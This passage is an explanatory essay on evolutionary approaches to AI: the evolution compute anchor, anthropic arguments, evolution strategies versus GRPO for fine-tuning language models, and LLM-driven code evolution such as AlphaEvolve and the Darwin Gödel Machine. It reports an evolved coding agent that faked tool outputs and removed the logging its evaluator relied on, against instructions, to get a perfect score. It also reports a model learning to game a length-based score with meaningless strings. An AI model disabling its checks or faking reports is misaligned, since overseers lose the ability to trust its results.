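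Winfield then estimated the energy needed for artificial evolution. Evolving a robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons might take 100 candidates, 1,000 generations and ten hours on a PC, using 9,000 kilojoules. Because a human brain has far more connections than a worm's, he expected the energy to rise by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², or more if complex creatures take longer to test. In the blog post *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (2014), he estimated that simulating and testing one human-level candidate would take 0.1 EJ. He multiplied this by a million to allow for population, generations, co-evolving species and failed attempts, which gave 100,000 EJ, or nearly 200 years of human energy use.

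This calculation seems to count the population and the generations twice. The 0.1 EJ comes from scaling up the whole 9,000-kilojoule run, which already included 100,000 tests. Counting them once gives about 1 EJ, less than a day of human energy use. This figure is no better as a forecast, because it assumes that evolving human-level intelligence takes no more candidates and generations than evolving a controller with 100 neurons. The energy per test is easier to estimate than the number of tests, which could be almost anything.

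Apart from the arithmetic, Winfield also objects that complex artificial creatures will need whole ecosystems of competing and cooperating species, because in nature organisms change the conditions in which others evolve. Nobody knows how to keep such a system going for long enough, and he expects it to need many orders of magnitude more energy.

### Observers see only the successes

All these estimates describe a single planet on which evolution succeeded. Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if nearly every planet succeeded, because the failed planets have nobody on them to notice. This is the observation selection objection to the second premise. It also changes what the anchor means, because if one planet in *N* succeeds, engineers who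 repeat the process should expect to run it for about *N* planets, which would take 10⁴¹ × *N* operations.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strength of the objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In their example, a coin toss creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. If you also accept the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is itself evidence that there are many people. That favours tails by a hundred to one before you look at the room number, so once you have looked, heads and tails are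 equally likely.

With the second assumption, the objection nearly disappears. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers, so our existence makes easy evolution vastly more likely. But the same reasoning makes us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist if we start with any nonzero probability that they do, which many people will find hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence gives no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, so we have to rely on other evidence.

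### Octopuses, crows and the time remaining

The most useful evidence comes from abilities that evolved in animals outside our own ancestry, because we could have existed without those animals being intelligent, whereas we were bound to find intelligence among our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses separately evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One called Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution.

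So getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities probably didn't take extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom are cautious about concluding more than this. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some rare feature that made all its descendants easy to improve. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use proteins that the common ancestor already had. The intelligence of octopuses or crows may also be of a kind that can't be extended to the human level, just as a chess program's can't. And no other living species has reached that level, although humans may have prevented it by occupying the niche first.

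The timing of evolution on Earth is a second kind of evidence, though it is mixed. The physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about four billion years to appear, and that Earth's total habitable period is only a little longer. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in Earth's history. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so on most planets it never does.

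But the same reasoning limits how many unlikely steps could have occurred. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole habitable period. If a planet completes *n* hard steps in time, the chance that it finishes them within the first four-fifths of the period is about 0.8ⁿ. For seven steps this is 21%, the figure the economist Robin Hanson calculated for the Earth. For a hundred steps it is about two in ten billion, so a long series of lucky accidents is very unlikely. The model also suggests that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago.

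These limits apply to the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step could still be a one-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. AI engineers can ignore that step if it was the origin of life, since they already have working computers, but they may have to solve it themselves if it was the basic design of nervous systems. The evidence from animals makes a hard step between the first nervous systems and crows unlikely, but a hard step before or after that remains possible.

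### The anchor beside the training runs of 2026

AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives estimates for OpenAI's models, including nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The table compares some of these figures with Cotra's estimates, including one for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. The last column shows how long all the animals in Cotra's calculation would take to perform as many operations.

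| | Operations | Equivalent time in evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Training AlphaStar (2019) | 10²³ | 0.01 seconds |
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 0.1 seconds |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 seconds |
| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | nearly 10²⁷ | under 2 minutes |
| Evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | the whole period |

GPT-6 Astra therefore used about a hundred-trillionth of the anchor. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate it would take another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹. But the energy needed for the largest runs is doubling every year, according to Internazionale, and by 2030 a run may need as much energy as New York uses today. Sixteen more years of doubling would raise that to about 65,000 times what New York uses, so this growth will almost certainly stop long before it reaches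 the anchor.

AI became highly capable using far less computation than the evolution anchor. Gradient-based training produced the models of 2026, and agents built on such models have solved problems as hard as Navier–Stokes. Cotra's forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks too late. The evolution anchor was not the main reason, since keeping only the anchor based on the human brain would barely have changed the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error to underestimating progress in training methods, which cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year.

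This success is some evidence for the second premise. The observation selection objection does not apply to it, because researchers would still have been here to see the failures if every attempt to train an intelligent machine had failed. Larger runs have regularly produced more capable systems, as one would expect if there is a fairly smooth path to intelligence. However, the models had help from minds that had already evolved, which weakens the evidence. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. People wrote nearly all of it, and it contains languages, proofs, computer programs and explanations that took them thousands of years to work out. Even AlphaStar began by imitating human players. The 10²⁷ operations were used to learn from this human work, whereas the 10⁴¹ includes evolving the creatures that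 could produce it.

For the same reason, the gap of 14 orders of magnitude does not measure how much worse evolutionary search is than gradient-based training. Engineers could also score evolving networks on how well they predict human text, or start the search from an already trained network. Neither search would have to repeat the evolutionary history included in the anchor. Direct experiments are needed to determine how much computation selection requires when it has the same data and starting point as gradient-based training.

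## Evolution strategies compared with gradient-based training

Since 2025 several research groups have compared evolution strategies (ES) with gradient-based training on the same networks and tasks. They start with a language model already trained by gradient-based methods, then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a particular task. ES changes the network's weights by adding random noise, whereas in some other searches a language model proposes the changes.

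Evolution strategies (ES) are usually compared with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and backpropagation then makes the tokens (words and word fragments) of the better-than-average answers more likely. Both methods learn from scores alone, but only GRPO calculates how each weight contributed to an answer.

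### One step of ES

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) use a simple version of the method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Let θ be the list of all *d* weights in the network.

1. Draw *N* lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_*N*. Each list has *d* entries from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Make *N* copies of the network, giving copy *i* the weights θ + σε*ᵢ*. The noise scale σ is small, typically 0.001.
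3. Test every copy on the task to get its score, *Rᵢ*.
4. Subtract the average score from each *Rᵢ* and divide by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives *Zᵢ*.
5. Discard the copies and change the weights from θ to θ + (α/*N*) · Σ *Zᵢ*ε*ᵢ*, where α is a step size such as 0.0005.

If three copies score 10, 12 and 14, their *Z* values are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network moves away from the first copy's noise and towards the third's, while the second's has no effect. The copies only influence the direction of the step, and none of them survives into the next generation.

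The step follows an estimate of the slope of a smoothed score, *J*(θ), which is the average score of all possible noisy copies around θ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result that the slope of *J* is the average of ε · *R*(θ + σε), divided by σ. This is easy to check for a single weight when the score is a straight line with slope *g*. The score of a noisy copy is then *R*(θ) + *g*σε. Multiplying by ε and averaging removes the first term, because ε averages zero, and leaves *g*σ, because ε² averages one. Dividing by σ gives *g*.

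The result also holds for scores that jump. Suppose a network passes a test only if some weight is above zero. The score is flat on either side of zero, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. But if the weight is one σ below zero, 16% of the noisy copies pass, and at half a σ below, 31% do. The smoothed score therefore rises towards the threshold. Smoothing doesn't help when the weight is too far from the threshold. At ten σ below zero, practically no copy ever passes, so all the scores are the same.

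### Why a billion weights should be too many

Each list of noise points almost entirely in irrelevant directions. Its component along the true gradient is about 1 in size, while the rest of it has a length of about √*d*. Averaging over the copies helps, because the scores pick out the component along the gradient and the irrelevant parts partly cancel. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, calculate that a step moves the network a distance α along the gradient on average and α√((*d* − 1)/*N*) sideways. By Pythagoras, the squared cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is then

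1 / (1 + (*d* − 1)/*N*) ≈ *N* / (*N* + *d*).

The cosine of the angle between a step and the true gradient is 1 when the step points in exactly the right direction and 0 when it is at a right angle to it. With 30 copies and a billion weights, the squared cosine is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. The angle is then 89.99 degrees, and the network moves about 5,800 units sideways for every unit in the right direction. Reducing the angle to 45 degrees would take a billion copies per step. Even that figure assumes that the score is measured perfectly and changes linearly with the weights. Backpropagation calculates the whole gradient with a few times the computation needed for a single test.

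Earlier results did little to challenge this pessimism. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues showed that ES could roughly match reinforcement learning on video games and control tasks. The same year, Such and colleagues evolved networks of up to about four million weights using mutation alone. Qiu and colleagues, reviewing the period, found no ES run on more than a few million weights. The populations were also large. Qiu and colleagues say that Salimans's team used 10,000 copies, while Sarkar and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440. According to a 2019 theoretical analysis, the difficulty of searching among weights grows with the square of their number. Researchers therefore applied ES to only small parts of language models, in one case a final layer with 325 weights.

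### The results on language models

Qiu and colleagues instead used ES to train all the weights of models with up to eight billion weights, with only 30 copies of the model per step. Their main test was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. With the same number of scored answers for each method, ES raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 3 billion weights, from 10% to 60.5%, while GRPO reached 32.5%. ES also beat GRPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, on the other six models. The team used the same ES settings for every model but tuned GRPO and PPO separately for each one.

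Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, could not reproduce this apparently large advantage for ES. They compared the methods on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, using two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. Both teams tested the same two models on Countdown, so their scores can be compared. On Llama-3.2-1B, ES scored 16.8% in the first study and 15.2% in the second, while GRPO scored 14.5% and 37.6%. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 14.8% in the first study and 56.4% in the second. Most of the original gap probably reflects how well each team got GRPO to work.

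Other comparisons are closer. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found ES slightly ahead on four tasks when it ran for 300 steps. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared ES and GRPO using equal computing and found that GRPO usually improved accuracy more. *ESSAM* (Sun, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found plain ES about two points behind on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, when results were averaged across several models.

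| Study | Model and task | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, Countdown | 60.5% | 32.5% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7 1.5B, Countdown | 35% | 23% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Countdown | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Ba and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 73.2% | 78.1% |
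| Sun and colleagues | Several models, GSM8K | 76.0% | 78.3% |

Qiu's team makes a more modest claim for mathematics. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), a summary of the extended results by Cognizant, where much of the team works, reports that ES is competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems and improves models on Sudoku and ARC-AGI puzzles. On this evidence, ES is about as good as GRPO at fine-tuning, which is still surprising because the number of dimensions it must search suggested that it would barely work.

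### Why thirty copies can be enough

The squared cosine measures how well a step is aimed, not how much it improves the score, because moving sideways does no harm in directions that don't affect the score. Dailey and colleagues account for this by including curvature, which measures how fast the score falls away as the network moves in a given direction. Noise then reduces the expected gain from a step by α²/2*N* times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If *N* is 30 and a billion directions each have curvature *q*, the reduction is about 17 million × α²*q*. If only a thousand directions have that curvature and the rest are flat, it is about 17 × α²*q*. The reduction therefore depends on how many directions affect the score and hardly at all on the total number of weights.

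There is good evidence that a trained language model can be improved by adjusting only a few parameters or combinations of parameters. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that fine-tuning a small number of combined parameters can work as well as fine-tuning every weight. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes later work by Liang and colleagues in which a few directions accounted for most of the improvement in score, and an experiment in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters.

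Dailey and colleagues tested the explanation by taking single steps from saved networks with populations of different sizes. Larger populations improved the score more, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 copies, even though further copies kept making the step shorter by removing noise. Ba and colleagues found that bigger models needed fewer copies. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the training score by 0.035 in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with three billion. If every weight mattered equally, the bigger model's score should have fallen more.

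The kind of score also affects how well ES works with small populations. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a case where ES worked with a single pair of copies because the score changed in small amounts. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, the copies in a small population often tie, and tied scores give no direction for the update. With only two copies, dividing by the standard deviation also discards the size of the difference between their scores, since their *Z* values are always 1 and −1.

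Dailey and colleagues named their paper after an odd result. Partway through training, all 30 copies often scored worse than the network they came from, yet the training step still improved that network. In a space with billions of dimensions, random lists of noise have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between good and bad directions. With smaller noise, some copies scored better than the original, but training made less progress because small irregularities in the score hid the differences between directions.

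A search that accepts only copies at least as good as their parent, like the one-string search on the hundred-bit problems, would stall here. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, after shrinking its noise to the length of a normal step. This worked, but clearly less well than the weighted average. Much of the efficiency of ES comes from using the bad copies as well, so its success is little evidence of how well methods that breed from the best candidates would work.

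### What happens to the rest of the model

Weight changes that don't improve performance on the trained task can still affect other tasks. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. With evolution strategies (ES), Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, a gradient-based method, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. ES had changed most of the weights, while GRPO had left around 95% of them practically unchanged.

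Hoy and colleagues explain the distance the weights move as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, each step is pure noise of length α√(*d*/*N*), and *T* steps add up to α√(*Td*/*N*). In their main experiment α was 0.00075, *N* was 30 and the model had about four billion weights, so 100 steps should have moved it a distance of about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, compared with 1.00 for GRPO. After 400 steps spread over four tasks, the formula gives 173 and the measured distance was 173.00, which suggests the weights would have moved almost as far if the scores had been meaningless.

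Most of this movement had no effect on the tasks. When Hoy and colleagues blended the weights of the ES and GRPO models in various proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals, even though the two methods had moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. But changes that don't affect Countdown may affect other abilities. After the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with ES and fell by 1.3 with GRPO. The clearest loss was in a single run on Llama-3.2-3B, where Countdown accuracy dropped from 37.4% to 20.3% as ES trained the model on the three later tasks, while the GRPO version improved slightly.

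Ba and colleagues doubt that drift causes forgetting. Their ES models drifted 41 to 44 times as far as their GRPO models, but generally kept their performance on tasks they weren't trained on. Ba and colleagues could also reset most of the changed weights, starting with the smallest changes, without losing much of what the model had learned. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, meaning that the model adapted too closely to its training examples, of which there were only 200.

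Overfitting is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. Hoy and colleagues also trained on 200 examples per task and report that performance held up on new questions from those tasks. They found that moving a model's weights in random directions reduced its general abilities about as much as moving them equally far in the ES direction. Drift can therefore do damage by itself if it goes far enough, and Ba's models may not have drifted that far. Runs that varied only the number of training examples would help separate the two explanations.

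The random-walk formula suggests that using four times as many copies would halve the drift, but this would require four times as many tests. Stopping earlier also limits the drift, and Hoy and colleagues cut ES to 100 steps per task for this reason, at some loss of accuracy. With either remedy, a Countdown score still contains no information about any other ability. That is true for GRPO as well, but GRPO mostly leaves alone what the score doesn't measure, whereas ES changes it at random. If a developer had earlier trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, nothing in the Countdown score would protect that training from the noise.

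### Gaming the score and variety of answers

Besides forgetting abilities that the score doesn't measure, a model can raise its score in a way nobody wanted. ES avoided this better than GRPO in the one direct test. Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model to answer briefly, scoring each answer only by how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a question asking for a primary colour. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. With ES, it reached similar scores without any such penalty and never produced these strings.

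The proposed explanation is that ES improves the average score of a group of networks with similar weights. A trick that works only for one exact choice of weights does badly when noise disturbs them, so ES tends to avoid it. This is reasonable, but it only protects against fragile tricks. Because the score depends on length, "Dog" would score the same as the correct answer "Red". If a network reliably gave wrong answers of the right length, networks with similar weights would score just as well, and averaging would not steer ES away from it. The experiment also covers just one model and one task, with four runs per reported setting. It justifies testing ES further for this purpose, but not yet relying on it when the measure is poor.

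ES also seems to preserve more variety in a model's answers. Ba and colleagues measured how often at least one of 32 attempts at a question was correct. For Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six tasks, this was 78.6% of questions before training, 80.4% after ES and 77.0% after GRPO. On a single attempt, GRPO did best, with 47.1% correct, compared with 45.9% after ES and 44.1% before training. GRPO seems to make a model more consistent partly by concentrating on solutions the model already produces often, so the model loses some that it used to find occasionally. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, report the same pattern on mathematics problems.

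One reason may be the mixture of copies that ES tests. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time. If each makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. For two attempts by a single network that succeeds half the time, the chance is 75%. Ba and colleagues prove that a varied population always has this advantage over a uniform one with the same average. But ES discards the population and keeps one network, so the benefit lasts only if the update carries it over, and they prove that it does under certain conditions. The measured gains over the untrained model are small, and almost zero for the seven-billion-weight model. They matter most where a reliable check, such as running a program, can pick out the correct attempt.

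### Memory, speed and larger populations

ES needs less memory than backpropagation, which has to store intermediate results from the whole calculation. ES needs little more memory than running the model does. It doesn't even have to store the noise, since the program can recreate each list from its seed, the short number that started the random number generator. Sun and colleagues report that their version of ES used about a tenth of the memory of GRPO and an eighteenth of that of PPO. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of a different version of ES, reports only 21% to 51% less memory than GRPO, along with 15% to 50% less time per step. The size of the advantage evidently depends on how engineers set up both methods.

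Large populations remained slow because every copy needed its own full set of noise. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL to address this. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary ES draws about 16.8 million random numbers per copy. EGGROLL can draw one number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in total, and fill in each entry by multiplying its row's number by its column's number. All the copies can then share the main calculation, with a small correction for each. With large populations, this made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster, reaching as much as 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

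Noise of this kind is much less varied in any one copy, but adding up many copies restores the variety. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this noise increases the variance of the estimated direction by only about 0.1% for a table 4,096 wide. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a 14-billion-weight model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. GRPO needed too much memory to run in the same setting.

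### Training a model from scratch

Fine-tuning starts from a network that can already do part of the task. A network with random weights would solve no Countdown puzzles, and neither would its noisy copies, so every score would be zero and ES would have no direction to follow. Very little prior ability may be enough, since the smallest model that Qiu and colleagues tested solved 0.1% of the puzzles before training and 14.4% after it. But that prior ability came from gradient-based training on human text, which also produced the network in which only a few directions matter.

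ES can train some networks from random weights. Dailey and colleagues used it with only 16 copies to train a network of 60,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to predict the next character of a text, a task that gives partial credit from the start. The model's weights were whole numbers, which ordinary gradient-based training handles badly. Populations ranged from 2 to 1,048,576 copies, and the smallest did far worse than the largest. The best model needed 3.40 bits to encode each character (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a conventional network of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation on equally large batches of text. However, with the largest population, ES used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The extra computing could make sense if text were scarce and computing plentiful. Both results are poor by current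 standards, as large language models need less than one bit per character of English.

Fine-tuning is much easier than training from scratch because the scores carry little information. A typical run by Dailey and colleagues took 500 steps with 30 copies of the model, which makes 15,000 scores. Each copy attempted 800 problems. If its score was the number it solved, that score carried at most log₂ 801, or about 9.6 bits. The whole run therefore supplied at most about 145,000 bits, roughly as much as 3,000 words of plain text. That can be enough to bring out a skill that a model nearly has, but a model starting from nothing would also have to learn the language the problems are written in.

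## Evolutionary search with language models proposing the changes

Random changes can improve a network's weights, but they break most computer code, as Holland observed about FORTRAN. A language model trained on human code can instead generate the kind of change a programmer might make. In these searches, the model's weights usually stay fixed while a program evolves, and an automatic test determines which versions survive.

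### Random and informed edits

In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google described AutoML-Zero, a system that started from empty programs and inserted, deleted or altered basic mathematical instructions at random. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. But even for a simple task, a good algorithm could be as rare as one in a trillion candidates. The search was practical only because almost any sequence of these instructions would run, and because one processor core could test thousands of candidates a second.

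A language model can reduce the number of tries by making several changes that depend on each other at once. Suppose an improvement needs three edits that are useless separately, and a random edit has one chance in 10,000 of being any particular one of them. Getting all three together takes about a trillion tries. If a language model suggests all three in one proposal out of a hundred, it takes about a hundred tries, which is far less computation even if each proposal takes a million times as much as a random edit. Yudkowsky's objection about interdependent parts is therefore much weaker here. This advantage comes from human programmers, because the model learned from their code which changes go together.

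Informed edits also rarely break a program. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and gave a language model the prompt from each one ten more times. In the median case, every resulting program ran and the evaluator accepted it. The new programs almost never matched the original exactly, but they typically reached about three-quarters of its score. Writing a valid program from scratch is harder. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for fresh solutions to two geometry problems. Its attempts were valid 75% of the time on one and 20% on the other.

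### The archive and the loop

The first well-known system of this kind was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It evolved a single short function at a time. One function built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, larger than any such set known before. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can evolve whole files of code.

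An AlphaEvolve user supplies a working but possibly crude program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The search then repeats five steps.

1. Pick a parent from the archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
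3. Ask a language model for edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. Apply the edits and run the new program through the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. Add promising programs to the archive with their scores.

If the search always chose the best program as the parent, the archive would soon fill with minor variants of one early success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses AlphaEvolve to speed up computing on encrypted data, mentions two ways to keep variety. An island model runs several populations that only occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites groups programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best in each group, so a short program competes only with other short ones.

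FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. Needing fewer samples makes it practical to work on problems where each candidate takes a long time to test. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. A thousand such tests take 100,000 hours, which a large company can run in parallel in a few days, but a million would take 100 million hours.

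### Results in mathematics and at Google

In AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a search program it evolved found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. This was the first improvement on Strassen's method in that setting for 56 years. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because they can be split into blocks repeatedly. For 4,096×4,096 matrices, six rounds of splitting reduce the number of multiplications by about 12% compared with Strassen's method.

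Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

Google DeepMind (2025) used AlphaEvolve on the company's own computing as well. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another evolved program made a matrix calculation used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened their training by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to generate its edits, so it slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on.

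Other groups soon built similar systems that anyone can inspect. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. EvoX and AdaEvolve followed in 2026. EvoX also evolves its rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve adapts its search as it runs. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to its earlier announcement (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

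### Agents that edit their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and organises its work, and the agent can edit that code like any other. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can supply such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

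The search began with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 iterations, the search picked a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The child joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. The language model's weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

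On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best evolved agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included more precise file editing, several attempts at each task, and a step in which a model chose among the attempts. The evolved agent also outperformed the first when both used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solving 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks compared with 19%.

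Selection accounted for some of the apparent gain. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but the improvement was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. The remaining gain was still large, and the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot even though its search had used no Polyglot tasks.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that did not fake tool use. An agent would sometimes write what looked like a tool's output, such as a report that its code had passed a test, without having run the tool. The evaluator detected this using markers that the agent's code logged when it used a tool. One descendant removed this logging, despite an instruction not to. The evaluator could then no longer detect faked tool use, so the agent got a perfect score without having solved the problem. This was possible because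 the evaluator depended on code that the agents were free to edit.

Later systems have given agents more to edit or changed how the search picks parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

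### Evolution against repeated sampling

These results do not show how much evolution contributed, because a language model might have found equally good programs if asked often enough. In independent sampling, the model attempts the original problem from scratch each time, with no archive or parent programs to build on, and the researcher keeps the best answer.

Several tests give evolution and repeated prompting the same number of proposals, and evolution usually does better. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for dividing a mobile network's capacity among services, each method had 64 proposals per run. Evolution kept improving throughout, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few attempts. But Oved and colleagues at IBM found that evolution uses more tokens for the same number of proposals, because its prompts contain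 the parent and other programs from the archive. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the system and task, while an independent attempt used 4,000 to 6,000.

The experiments tested three evolutionary systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 proposals for each combination. They compared these systems with independent sampling using the same number of tokens, which allowed sampling about six times as many attempts. The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, as a range across the three systems. A dash marks an untested combination.

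| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem: spread points out in a triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Pack circles into a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Plan data transfers between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Schedule database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| Schedule work for language models | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

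With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations, including one where sampling was slightly ahead. Oved and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage claimed for evolution comes from unequal accounting. That is fair for GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini the average advantage was 30%, and counting tokens instead of proposals hardly reduced it. They can't yet predict which combinations of task and model will benefit from evolution.

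A percentage gap in score can also understate the difference in the number of samples needed. On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the best score by only 1.37%. Even if every further doubling helped as much, closing a gap of 23% would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples. On circle packing, the last doubling gave no improvement. A 4% lead there is worth about 0.1 on a score of 2.6, whereas competing methods often differ only in the third decimal place. That lead would matter to someone looking for a new record, but not to someone who wanted a reasonable packing.

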